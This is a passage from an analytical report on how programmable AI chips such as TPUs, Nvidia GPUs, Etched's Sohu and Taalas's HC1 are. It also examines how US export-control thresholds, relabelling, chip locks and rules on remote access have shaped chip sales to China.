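- the ability to train models as well as run them

Two of the narrowest designs come from start-ups. Etched announced Sohu, a chip for one family of models, in 2024, and Taalas launched HC1, a chip for one model, in 2026.

| Chip | Instructions and control flow | Number formats | Fastest at | Can train |
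|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU (2015) | About a dozen large instructions, no branching | 8-bit and 16-bit integers | Matrix multiplication | No |
| TPU v2 (2017) | Its own programs, with loops and branches | 16-bit and 32-bit floating point | Matrix multiplication | Yes |
| H100 GPU (2022) | C programs, with branches in every thread | 8 to 64 bits | Matrix multiplication | Yes |
| Sohu (announced 2024) | Settings for one family of models | 8-bit floating point | That family of models | No |
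| HC1 (2026) | Settings for one model | 3 and 6 bits | That model | No |

Training is the most demanding of the five. To run a model, a chip multiplies inputs by weights that stay the same. To train it, the chip must also calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as running the model, and then change the weights by tiny amounts. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and needs to grow by 0.0001. If 8-bit integers cover the range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so the change rounds to zero and the model learns nothing. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring values near 0.5 are less than a ten-millionth apart, so the change is kept.

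### Google's TPUs

Google built the first TPU only for running trained models and bought GPUs for training, according to Jouppi and colleagues. A server sent instructions to the chip, which did not fetch its own. One instruction could keep the chip busy for thousands of cycles, and none let it choose between two courses of action. The matrix unit took up about a quarter of the silicon and the control circuits only 2%.

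The second generation was a different kind of machine, with processor cores that fetch instructions from their own memory, as *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) describes. Each instruction can start eight operations at once: two on single numbers, two on rows of numbers, and four that move data to and from memory and the matrix unit. Programs can loop and branch. The matrix unit multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers and adds up the products in 32 bits, which preserves small changes to the weights. Google also replaced the memory, raising its bandwidth from 34 to 700 gigabytes per second.

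TPU v2 had half as many multipliers as its predecessor and ran at the same 700 million cycles per second, so its peak speed was 46 trillion operations per second, down from 92 trillion. But the numbers it multiplied had twice as many bits, so both chips have a total processing performance of about 736. This measure, used in American export rules, would not have distinguished TPU v2, which could train models, from its predecessor, which could only run them.

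Later TPUs mostly added more of the same hardware. TPU v4 has eight matrix units, up from two in v2, and they run 50% faster, which accounts for its 275 trillion operations per second. Google also added processors, taking up about 5% of the chip, that look up entries in the large tables recommendation systems use. For years outside programmers could use the hardware only through Google's compiler, but a newer tool, Pallas, lets them write their own low-level routines.

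People have also run software other than neural networks on TPUs. In 2019 Yang, Chen and colleagues at Google simulated the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and respond to their neighbours. To use the matrix unit, they had to write the sum of each magnet's neighbours as a matrix multiplication. For example, if four magnets in a row have the values 1, −1, 1 and 1, multiplying them by a matrix with the rows (0, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the sums −1, 2, 0 and 1. This takes 16 multiply-accumulates to do the work of two additions, but the matrix unit is so fast that the multiplication can still be faster.

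Scientists in the early 2000s had expressed their calculations as graphics operations in much the same way. The resemblance supports the premise that AI accelerators are becoming more programmable, although TPUs do not yet have anything like the range of scientific and commercial software that followed CUDA. But Google has also made a more specialized TPU, the v4i, which has one core instead of two. It began using the chip in 2020 to run trained models.

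### Phones and laptops

Phones and laptops have smaller accelerators, usually called neural processing units. Qualcomm's began as Hexagon, a programmable processor for sound and radio signals. Qualcomm added instructions that operate on long rows of numbers in the mid-2010s and a separate, specialised matrix unit in 2018.

Intel's laptop processors have moved the other way. They combine fixed multiplier arrays with small programmable processors, which handle the steps of a neural network other than matrix multiplication. Between its 2023 and 2024 designs, Intel increased the number of programmable processors from 4 to 12 and made each one's registers four times as wide. This made the programmable part up to 12 times as fast, while the multiplier arrays became only about 4 times as fast. Still, a program that used only the programmable part would get little of the advertised speed, and neither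 company's chip has become a different kind of device.

### Matrix circuits inside GPUs

Nvidia added tensor cores to its V100 GPU in 2017. A tensor core multiplies two small matrices and adds a third. On the V100, each one does 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, and each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The chip has 640 tensor cores running at 1.53 billion cycles per second, which gives 640 × 64 × 2 × 1.53 billion ≈ 125 trillion operations per second. The ordinary arithmetic units do 15.7 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers.

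The gap has widened since then:

| GPU | 16-bit matrix operations (trillions per second) | Ordinary 32-bit operations (trillions per second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 15.7 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 19.5 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 67 | 15 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 75 | 30 |

The CUDA function for multiplying matrices that ran on the GeForce 8800 would still run on a B200, so the newer chip is no less programmable in the strict sense. But the function would leave the tensor cores idle, and they provide most of the chip's speed. Even a small share of operations run outside the tensor cores takes a disproportionate amount of time. If an H100 ran 1% of a model's operations on its ordinary 32-bit units and then the rest on its tensor cores, each at peak speed, that 1% would take 13% of the total time.

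Nvidia has also reduced the choice of fast number formats. Its B300 does about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with about 37 trillion on the B200. Nvidia gave up this speed, which scientific simulation needs, to make room for the 4-bit arithmetic that helps run language models. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue.

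The share of a GPU devoted to matrix multiplication is disputed. Etched estimated in 2024 that only 3.3% of the H100's transistors multiply matrices. The chip has 528 tensor cores with 512 multiply-accumulate circuits each, and at Etched's estimate of 10,000 transistors per circuit, these use about 2.7 billion of its 80 billion transistors. The 3.3% figure is plausible, but it does not support Etched's conclusion that programmability uses up most of the rest. The remaining transistors include on-chip memory and connections to other chips, which a specialised chip also needs. On the first TPU, which was hardly programmable, memory for data took up more of the silicon than arithmetic did.

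### Chips that only run models

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU, founded Groq in 2016 and developed a chip that became known for fast inference (running trained models). Groq's compiler schedules each instruction for a specific clock cycle in advance, so the chip can omit much of the circuitry that other processors use to manage delays. The chip has an instruction set and can run many kinds of model, but it gives up some control flow at run time in return for speed.

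In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026). In March 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of programmable AI chips, unveiled a more specialised chip based on that technology, the Groq 3. OpenAI has also designed its first accelerator, Jalapeño. In an interview with Lorica, *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (2026), OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, explained the project largely as a way to make inference cheaper.

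Etched went much further with Sohu. Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and Etched planned to build it into the chip's circuits. Sohu would run no other kind of network and would not train any. Etched removed most of the control logic to make room for multipliers. It claimed that eight chips would process more than 500,000 tokens per second with a model of 70 billion weights, as much as 160 H100s. At two operations per weight for each token, that is 70,000 trillion operations per second, or 8,750 trillion per chip. Etched expected to keep more than 90% of the multipliers busy, so each chip's peak would be up to about 9,700 trillion, five times the H100's peak with 8-bit numbers. The rest of the claimed 20-fold advantage per chip would have to come from keeping the multipliers busier than a GPU does.

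Etched did not bring that design to market. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company instead developed an inference chip for several kinds of model. The first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, installed a rack in July 2026. A company announcement on VCAonline, *Etched Raises $700M at a $21B Valuation*, mentions "non-transformer designs" among the models already running. According to *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026), the chips still do not support training.

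The new chip's performance is harder to judge than its flexibility. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) puts its sustained speed at more than 80% of peak on very large models but gives no peak speed and no benchmark results. Jane Street says it is pleased with its early tests, but it also led Etched's latest funding round. Etched's change of plan is better evidence than either claim, because it went against the company's own sales pitch. In 2024 Etched told investors that its chips would be useless if another design replaced the transformer, and two years later it was selling its new chip as protection against that risk.

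### A chip for one model

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, specialised even more than Etched had planned to. It built Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, into the wiring of its HC1 chip. Bajic reports a speed of 17,000 tokens per second for a single user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's launch announcement. Taalas offered the chip through an online demonstration and a service for developers, although the model it runs is small and was already well behind the best.

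According to *Taalas HC1* in the newsletter Kaitchup, Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, reaches about 2,000 tokens per second with the same model, and Groq reaches about 600. Taalas also claimed that HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, which implies about 233 tokens per second for the H200. That baseline is weak, because with 8-bit weights the H200's memory is fast enough for up to 600 tokens per second. At that speed, HC1's advantage would shrink to a factor of 28. HC1 also stores its weights in only 3 or 6 bits, which Bajic concedes makes its answers somewhat worse.

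Users can change the model in two ways: by setting how much text it takes into account, and by loading low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the fixed ones. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, for example, an adapter might consist of one matrix of 4,096 × 16 and another of 16 × 4,096. The chip multiplies the input by both and adds the result to the output of the built-in matrix. The adapter has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million it adjusts. Adapters can change the model's style or improve it at a particular task, but they cannot turn Llama into a different model.

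In August 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas. It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on later conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). A second Taalas chip, for models of about 20 billion weights, is still in preparation. AMD wants to use Taalas's technology alongside its GPUs. It has not explained how the two will work together, according to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026).

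### How much of the market is custom

Custom chips, which companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, are gaining on GPUs but remain a minority. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026. In the same forecast, custom chip shipments grow by 44.6% and GPU shipments by 16.1%. If the rest of the market is GPUs and servers grow at the same rates as chips, the custom share was about 24% in 2025 and would reach half around 2031 if those rates continued.

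Servers differ in power, so their number is only a rough guide to computing capacity. The research institute Epoch AI measures capacity directly, but breaks it down by owner. At the end of 2025, Google had more than any other company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly a quarter of worldwide capacity. Most of this comes from TPUs, but Google also owns many Nvidia GPUs, so its TPUs account for somewhat less than a quarter of the world's total.

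The growing share of custom chips does not mean that AI hardware is becoming less programmable. TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are both custom chips, and Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists them, along with Huawei's Ascend, among the chips used to train well-known models. According to Dilmegani's *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers*, Amazon introduced a chip for inference in 2019 and a separate one for training in 2020, but its training chip now does both. Chips that only run models make up a small part of the custom share, and chips with a built-in model make up a negligible part.

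### The case for specialisation

In a research brief, Thompson and Spanuth (2019) describe how general-purpose processors came to dominate the market. Early computers were so expensive that only a few users, such as the armed forces, could justify buying them. Those sales paid for better and cheaper chips, which attracted more buyers and so funded further improvements. With all that investment, general-purpose processors soon overtook chips designed for a single task.

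*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) argues that this cycle is breaking down because general processors now improve much more slowly. A specialised chip that was 10 times as fast as a general processor kept its lead for about six years when general processors improved by 48% a year, but would keep it for thirty at 8% a year. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that the maker of a chip with a hundredfold advantage once had to produce about 83,000 units to recover the design cost, but only 15,000 after the slowdown. As the most valuable tasks move to specialised chips, general processors lose customers and improve more slowly still.

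AI companies are large enough to pass such thresholds easily. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Etched put the cost of a chip project at $50 million to $100 million. A company that spends $10 billion on running its models would recover that by saving 1%.

These calculations assume that the task stays the same, but AI workloads have changed. In July 2016 two older designs, multi-layer perceptrons and long short-term memory networks, made up 90% of the work on Google's TPUs, and transformers did not yet exist. By October 2022 transformers accounted for 57% of the training on TPU v4, as Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues reported in *TPU v4* (2023). A chip that could run only the leading designs of 2016 could not have run most of this training.

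Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, adds that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips, even if another idea is better, and that specialised chips make the alternatives more expensive to try. For example, Barham and Isard found in 2019 that capsule networks, a design for recognising images, ran poorly on GPUs and TPUs because their main operation did not map well onto the chips' fast matrix routines.

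Hooker warns about specialisation, but Etched used the same idea in 2024 to promote it. If hardware decides which designs win, a fast transformer chip would help keep transformers in the lead and so protect its own market. This may have been right about transformers in general, which have kept their lead, but it was a less reliable guide to building a chip because the details of transformers keep changing. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, which backed the redesigned chip, gives the opposite reason for its choice in *Partnering with Etched*, which points out that models change every few weeks.

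Another way to handle changing models is to make new chips quickly, as Taalas does. Only two of the more than 100 layers in its chip design differ from one model to the next, and it says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months. If a company uses a model for six months, the chip is useful for the last four. Etched, by contrast, took three years to deliver its first rack, so it had to guess what models would look like three years ahead. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that AMD bought Taalas partly for this short design cycle, as AI tools make it much cheaper to start a new chip. A company could then adapt to new models without programmable chips, as long as it kept buying new chips.

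### Training and inference go separate ways

Flexible chips are useful for training because developers try many designs without knowing which will work, and they change number formats and the way they divide a model among thousands of chips. The main training chips have therefore kept, or acquired, their own programs and control flow. In inference, a company may run the same model billions of times, so a small saving on each answer from using a specialised chip adds up.

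Some AI accelerators are thus becoming more programmable, as graphics chips did, while chipmakers are also moving from programmable designs to specialised ones. TPUs have become more programmable, though they remain much less general than GPUs. Inference chips more closely resemble the fixed-function graphics chips of the early 1990s, but those graphics chips took over the mass market within a few years, whereas GPUs still run a large share of the world's inference. AMD and Nvidia are adding specialised chips to their ranges while keeping programmable ones, and AMD has announced a joint inference system with Cerebras.

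Modern training includes a good deal of inference, so the two kinds of work overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model grades them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the model writes four answers of equal length and the developer trains it on only one, the writing takes 8 of every 14 operations, or 57%. An inference chip that can load new weights could do that part while GPUs or TPUs did the rest. HC1 could do it only by loading a new adapter, because every round of training would change the model's main weights and the chip's copy of them is fixed.

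## Redesigning, relabelling and locking chips to stay below a threshold

Nvidia has repeatedly changed its chips to meet the limits in American export rules so that it could keep selling them in China. After the first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, it slowed two chips' connections to other chips but left their speed at AI arithmetic unchanged. After the second, in October 2023, it released chips that scored just below the new limits. These changes had little to do with programmability, because a maker can slow down a fixed-function chip just as easily. Programmability matters more when a rule depends on a chip's intended use, because the owner of a programmable gaming card can also use it for AI.

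Companies have four legal ways to stay outside a threshold:

- Designing to the limit: making a chip whose rated figures are just below the threshold.
- Relabelling: selling a chip under a different name or for a different market so that an exemption covers it.
- Locking: leaving circuits in a chip but preventing the buyer from using them, either altogether or for one purpose.
- Remote use: running work on a controlled chip in another country without importing it.

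These methods differ in how much capability the user ends up with. A chip designed to stay within the limit is slower in at least one respect. A relabelled chip is as fast as before, a locked chip may regain its speed, and a rented chip runs at full speed.

### The transfer-rate test

Under the October 2022 rule, exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China only if its arithmetic score was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second figure counted all the chip's connections, in both directions, except those to memory. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 and its dedicated links carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so officials probably set the thresholds to cover that chip. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results.

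Nvidia announced the A800 a month after the rule. The government had warned the company in August 2022 that the A100 would need a licence for China. The A100 has 12 links of 50 gigabytes per second each, and the A800 has eight. Including its PCI Express connection, the A800 reaches 464 gigabytes per second in total. In March 2023 Nvidia did the same to the newer H100 to make the H800.

| Chip | Arithmetic score | Dedicated links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
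|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 400 | 3,350 |

Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit performance to about 1 trillion operations per second, compared with the H100's 67 trillion. This reduces the adjusted peak performance (APP) of a server with eight of the chips from 160 weighted teraflops to about 2.4, which may be why Nvidia did it. The cut hardly affected AI developers, who do not use 64-bit arithmetic to train models.

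Slowing the links between chips slows training by a much smaller proportion. Suppose a training step on A100s takes 1.2 seconds, of which the chips spend 1 second calculating and 0.2 seconds exchanging data. On A800s, the exchange would take 0.3 seconds and the whole step 1.3 seconds, or 8% longer. The exchange takes 2.25 times as long on H800s as on H100s, so a step with the same split between calculation and exchange on H100s would take 21% longer on H800s. Developers can reduce the delay by having the chips calculate while they exchange data.

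The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s in 2024. According to its technical report, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processor groups on each chip for moving data and wrote their own low-level routines for the job. The H800's programmability made this possible and so let DeepSeek recover some of the performance lost to the limit, though it had not helped Nvidia get the chip below that limit.

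When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the rule in October 2023, it said that chips outside the original control could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It did not name the chips, but the description fits the A800 and H800. The new entry dropped the transfer-rate test, so a fast chip needed a licence whatever its transfer rate. In the same document, the Bureau told a commenter that it was keeping the test, but the entry does not contain one.

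The controls covered only chips that were fast in two respects, so Nvidia could avoid them by reducing just one. It reduced link speed, which its customers needed less than the other. Any chipmaker would have had reason to respond to a limit on link speed the same way.

### Just below the 2023 limits

The 2023 rule sets thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. A data-centre chip falls outside the entry if its TPP is below 1,600, or if its TPP is below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2. Nvidia prepared three data-centre chips for China that each met one of these conditions.

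| Chip | TPP | Density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Each of the three chips is below its nearest limit by no more than 4%, and that limit is different for each chip. This is strong evidence that Nvidia designed them to stay within the rule, because coincidence is a less likely explanation for three such results than for one.

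The H20's density is calculated on the assumption that it has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100. Officials had aimed the density test at small chips, but a maker can also lower a large chip's density by disabling most of its arithmetic circuits, which reduces its TPP but not its area. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon to stay below a density of 3.2. The H20 is therefore an expensive way to comply, since it uses about as much silicon as an H100 but performs far less arithmetic.

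In the H20, Nvidia kept everything that the new measures did not cover. The chip has the same 900 gigabytes per second of link bandwidth as the H100, which was allowed once officials had dropped the transfer-rate test. Its memory is faster than the H100's, so it could give a single user of an 8-gigabyte language model up to 500 tokens per second, compared with 419 on the H100. For training, however, it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic performance.

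Designing chips to stay just under the limit therefore worked almost completely against the 2022 rule but only partly against the 2023 rule. The A800 could do nearly all the work of an A100, while the H20 was much weaker than the H100 at training. Lowering a chip's TPP makes training slower, but the chip can still run trained models quickly. Programmability again made no difference, since the maker of a fixed-function chip could also disable multipliers.

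### The H20 from 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or combination of the two. Officials imposed it by letter and left the TPP limits unchanged. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried about the chip ending up in Chinese supercomputers. The company recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use.

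The government reversed course within months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August the Commerce Department began issuing them. President Trump said the government would receive 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

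In January 2026 the government opened an export route for the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security now considers applications case by case for chips below certain limits on TPP and memory speed, but only if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This excludes new chips designed to fit just below the limits. Exports also may not exceed half of American shipments, which excludes chips made only for China because they have no American shipments. Nvidia created the H20 for the Chinese market, so these conditions leave little room for it.

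The conditions on American sales address, in a way that no numerical threshold can, the problem of chips designed to fall just below a limit. Officials set the limits to fit products that American customers were already buying, so makers had no opportunity to design around the limits afterwards. The disadvantage is that the list of eligible chips will become outdated, because no later chip can be added without a new rule.

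### The law as written

Nvidia has consistently defended these chips as compliant. It told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test and that users could not program it to exceed that test. A year later it said its work on the next chips followed clear government guidelines. A company has good reasons to take this view, because sellers need to be able to rely on a published threshold. A rule that also prohibited chips just below the threshold would in effect set a lower, unpublished one.

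Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that enabled China to do AI, she would control it "the very next day". The letter about the H20 came 16 months later, under a different administration. Raimondo also said in December 2023 that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, as long as they were not the most advanced. She objected to chips that preserved the capability officials wanted to deny, but accepted much slower ones.

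The Bureau of Industry and Security took a less confrontational view in its 2023 rule. Commenters had argued that exporters' compliance programmes made more controls unnecessary. The Bureau replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written", so they could not replace rules aimed at a new problem. On this view, a maker that designs a chip to stay within the limit has done nothing wrong, and officials are responsible for changing the limit if the chip is too capable. The A800 fits this view well, since Nvidia broke no rule by selling it and officials learned from its sales which part of the rule was weak.

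### Gaming cards and the data-centre test

The 2023 rule exempts a chip if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is below 4,800. A company therefore cannot exempt a chip designed for data centres just by advertising it to gamers. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the exemption so that the control would not gradually extend to ordinary products as they became faster. Gaming chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more remain controlled, but exporters can ship them to China under the same notification procedure as the weaker data-centre chips.

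The exporter first decides for itself whether a chip qualifies, as exporters do when classifying most goods. The Bureau can later disagree and penalise a wrong classification. The exemption does not define "designed" or "marketed", so a dispute would depend on evidence such as advertisements, customer lists and product features that are useful only in servers.

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with 11% fewer processors and a TPP of about 4,708, which is 2% below the limit. It has the same 24 gigabytes of memory and the same memory speed as the original, and Nvidia said it was about 5% slower in demanding games. An owner could exceed the limit by raising the clock speed slightly more than 2%, as gamers often do, but the rule uses the maker's claimed speed.

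The RTX 4090D depends on the exemption as well as on its score. Its density is about 7.7, so it would need a licence if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. Nvidia uses the same silicon design in the L20, which it does sell for data centres:

| Chip | Market | TPP | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | Gaming | 4,708 | 7.7 |
| L20 | Data centres | 1,912 | 3.1 |

The gaming card can do almost two and a half times as much arithmetic as the data-centre card, and neither needs a licence under the entry. This is hard to justify on a strict reading, because the entry covers integrated circuits and Nvidia clearly designed this circuit partly for data centres. In practice, Nvidia classifies each finished product separately, according to which circuits are active and who is meant to buy it. The strict reading would bring many gaming cards under control, since makers often save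 money by using one design for several markets.

The exemption reflects some real differences between gaming and data-centre cards. The L20 has twice as much memory as the RTX 4090D. Gaming cards of this generation have no dedicated links, and most have bulky coolers that fit badly into servers. Nvidia's licence for its gaming software has also prohibited most use in data centres since about the start of 2018, long before the export rules, because the company wanted businesses to buy its more expensive cards. A determined buyer can still use gaming cards for AI. In late 2023 the trade press reported that Chinese workshops were rebuilding RTX 4090 cards to fit into servers.

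Programmability matters more to relabelling than to the design of the H20. A label helps an AI developer only if the chip can run AI, and gaming cards can because Nvidia made them programmable and later added circuits for matrix multiplication. Relabelling a GeForce 256 would have been pointless because it could only draw graphics. The graphics precedent therefore supports one narrow prediction, that an exemption for consumer graphics cards becomes harder to defend as the cards become more useful for other work.

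Officials no longer let the seller alone decide how a chip is labelled. Chip factories must also presume that advanced logic chips are intended for data centres, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia was on the first list of designers exempt from the presumption. Other designers cannot get a chip made and shipped just by calling it a gaming product. Since November 2026, the evidence that a factory may accept has also depended on where the designer or its parent company is based.

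### Chips and computers that ship with a lock

Long before the AI rules, computer makers sold machines with some processors locked, and customers could pay later to turn them on. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained how to rate such machines in its 2006 guide to APP. If only the maker or its agent could raise the speed, the exporter rated the machine as shipped and recalculated the score after any upgrade. Processors that the maker held back as spares did not count either. But if a machine had several modes, the exporter had to rate it in its fastest mode.

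Suppose a computer had 600 of the AMD processor cores in the guide's examples, joined by a specially designed network, and the maker had turned on only 480. Each core scores 0.00156 weighted teraflops, so the machine would score 0.749 as shipped, just below the threshold of 0.75 at the time, and 0.936 with all 600 cores running. If the buyer could turn on the other 120 without the maker's help, the exporter would have to count them from the start.

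This approach relies on the maker to keep control of the lock and report upgrades. That is reasonable for a machine the maker installs and services, but less so for a small card that may change hands several times. The current rule on AI chips does not address locks directly. A chip's theoretical maximum speed might include disabled circuits, but the advertised speed that exporters use would leave them out. Officials seem to accept leaving them out. When they restricted the H20 in 2025, they did not claim that its disabled circuits gave it the H100's score.

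Counting every disabled circuit would overstate what some chips can do. Chip makers routinely switch off parts of a chip because some parts come out of the factory faulty. The H100's full design has 144 processor groups, but Nvidia activates only 132 in the main version, and buyers can't use the other 12. It is more useful to distinguish circuits that the maker has disabled permanently from those that someone could turn on again.

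### The 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining

A lock can also restrict one use of a chip without affecting others. Nvidia tried this in February 2021 with the RTX 3060, a gaming card. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not get them. Nvidia limited the new card to about half its normal speed when mining Ethereum, and extended the limit to other models in the following months. It offered miners a separate range of cards without display outputs.

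The limit did not hold, and by mid-2022 miners were able to use the affected cards at full speed.

Mining was hard to limit because graphics chips have no mining circuit that a maker can switch off. A mining program uses the same whole-number arithmetic and memory reads as many other programs, so the limiter had to detect mining from how a program behaved. Stricter detection would miss fewer mining programs but could also slow down games. Miners could also change their software whenever they liked, and they earned more money from every increase in speed.

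Nvidia's graphics chips could therefore be used for mining because they were programmable, which also made the mining limit fragile. The maker of a fixed-function chip could have left out the function. A rule that allowed a programmable chip to run scientific simulations but required it to slow down when training AI would probably be fragile for the same reason. The mining limit is only one case, though, and Nvidia built it to manage a shortage rather than to protect national security.

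A lock is more promising when it limits a circuit rather than a use. In January 2025 Nvidia introduced the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China with as many processors as the ordinary RTX 5090 and almost the same speed in games, but a TPP of about 4,750 instead of about 6,700. Nvidia could make this cut because the card's AI speed comes mostly from its matrix circuits, which are separate from the processors that do most of the drawing. A limit on those circuits applies to every program, so the card does not need to detect which programs are doing AI work. Growing specialisation inside GPUs therefore makes it easier to limit AI work without affecting games, contrary to the argument from graphics chips that hardware changes will make control harder.

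### Using chips abroad

A company can use a chip it could not legally import by renting time on one in another country. American rules allowed this until recently. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this policy to a January 2009 official opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed in 2014. Under that opinion, selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the customer received no chip, software or technical knowledge.

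A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese companies could send their work to supercomputers elsewhere, possibly even in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do. For the time being, it dealt with a related case by requiring a licence, from November 2023, for chips that a Chinese company buys for its own data centre abroad.

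Officials confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied. According to Quartz (2026), there were questions at the time about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain advanced Nvidia chips without the necessary licences. Renting the chips from a non-Chinese company remained legal.

A limit of 12,000,000 units of combined total processing performance (TPP) took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to suppliers who know that a data centre will provide more than this to companies based in China, Macau or other places under American arms embargoes, or to their subsidiaries. The limit corresponds to about 758 H100s or 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. A customer below the limit can still train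 a sizeable model, but not quickly.

A limit on each data centre gives customers a reason to divide their work among several. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources and work as a unit, and Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to check whether this applies to them. A Chinese developer that rented 10,000,000 units from each of three unconnected providers would apparently stay below the limit at each one. But it would struggle to train one model across all three, because training requires fast, constant communication. Separate sites work well for answering users' questions, so splitting weakens the control of inference more than that of training.

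Under the rule, a data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit years after buying its chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Commerce Department may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

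Chip sellers and officials disagree about how much of the control on remote access is new. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls it a "logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed licences to obtain the same chips directly. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia told its customers the rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. According to Morrison Foerster, officials also made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If those assertions prevail, some rentals the industry regarded as lawful may turn out to have been violations.

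The rental gap arose because the rule controlled the movement of chips, while customers wanted only the results of their calculations. A badly chosen threshold was not the cause, since a rented H100 has the same TPP as an exported one. Programmability did not create the rental market either, since customers can use even Taalas's HC1, an almost fixed-function chip, from another country through the company's online service.

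Programmability complicates the exemption that lets data centres run commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, without a licence. Officials allow this because they do not consider such systems a comparable threat, but the same GPUs can also train a language model. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 20,000,000 units for product recommendations and then switches two-thirds of the chips to a language model. On a plain reading, the data centre now provides about 13,300,000 units that count towards the limit and needs a licence, although nobody has moved or altered a chip. The operator can notice the change only if it knows what its customer is running.

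## Whether training-compute thresholds depend on the chip

The training-compute thresholds in AI laws hardly depend on the chip. They count the operations used to train a model, and the same training takes about the same number of operations on a GPU, a TPU or any other chip. The argument's third premise, that present thresholds depend on the class of chip or on a measure tied to one function, is mostly wrong for models. Its best support is that the European Union's AI Act counts "floating-point" operations, so a developer could try to avoid the threshold by training with whole numbers. A bigger problem for the thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with fewer operations, and most of these methods would work on old chips.

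### The figures in force

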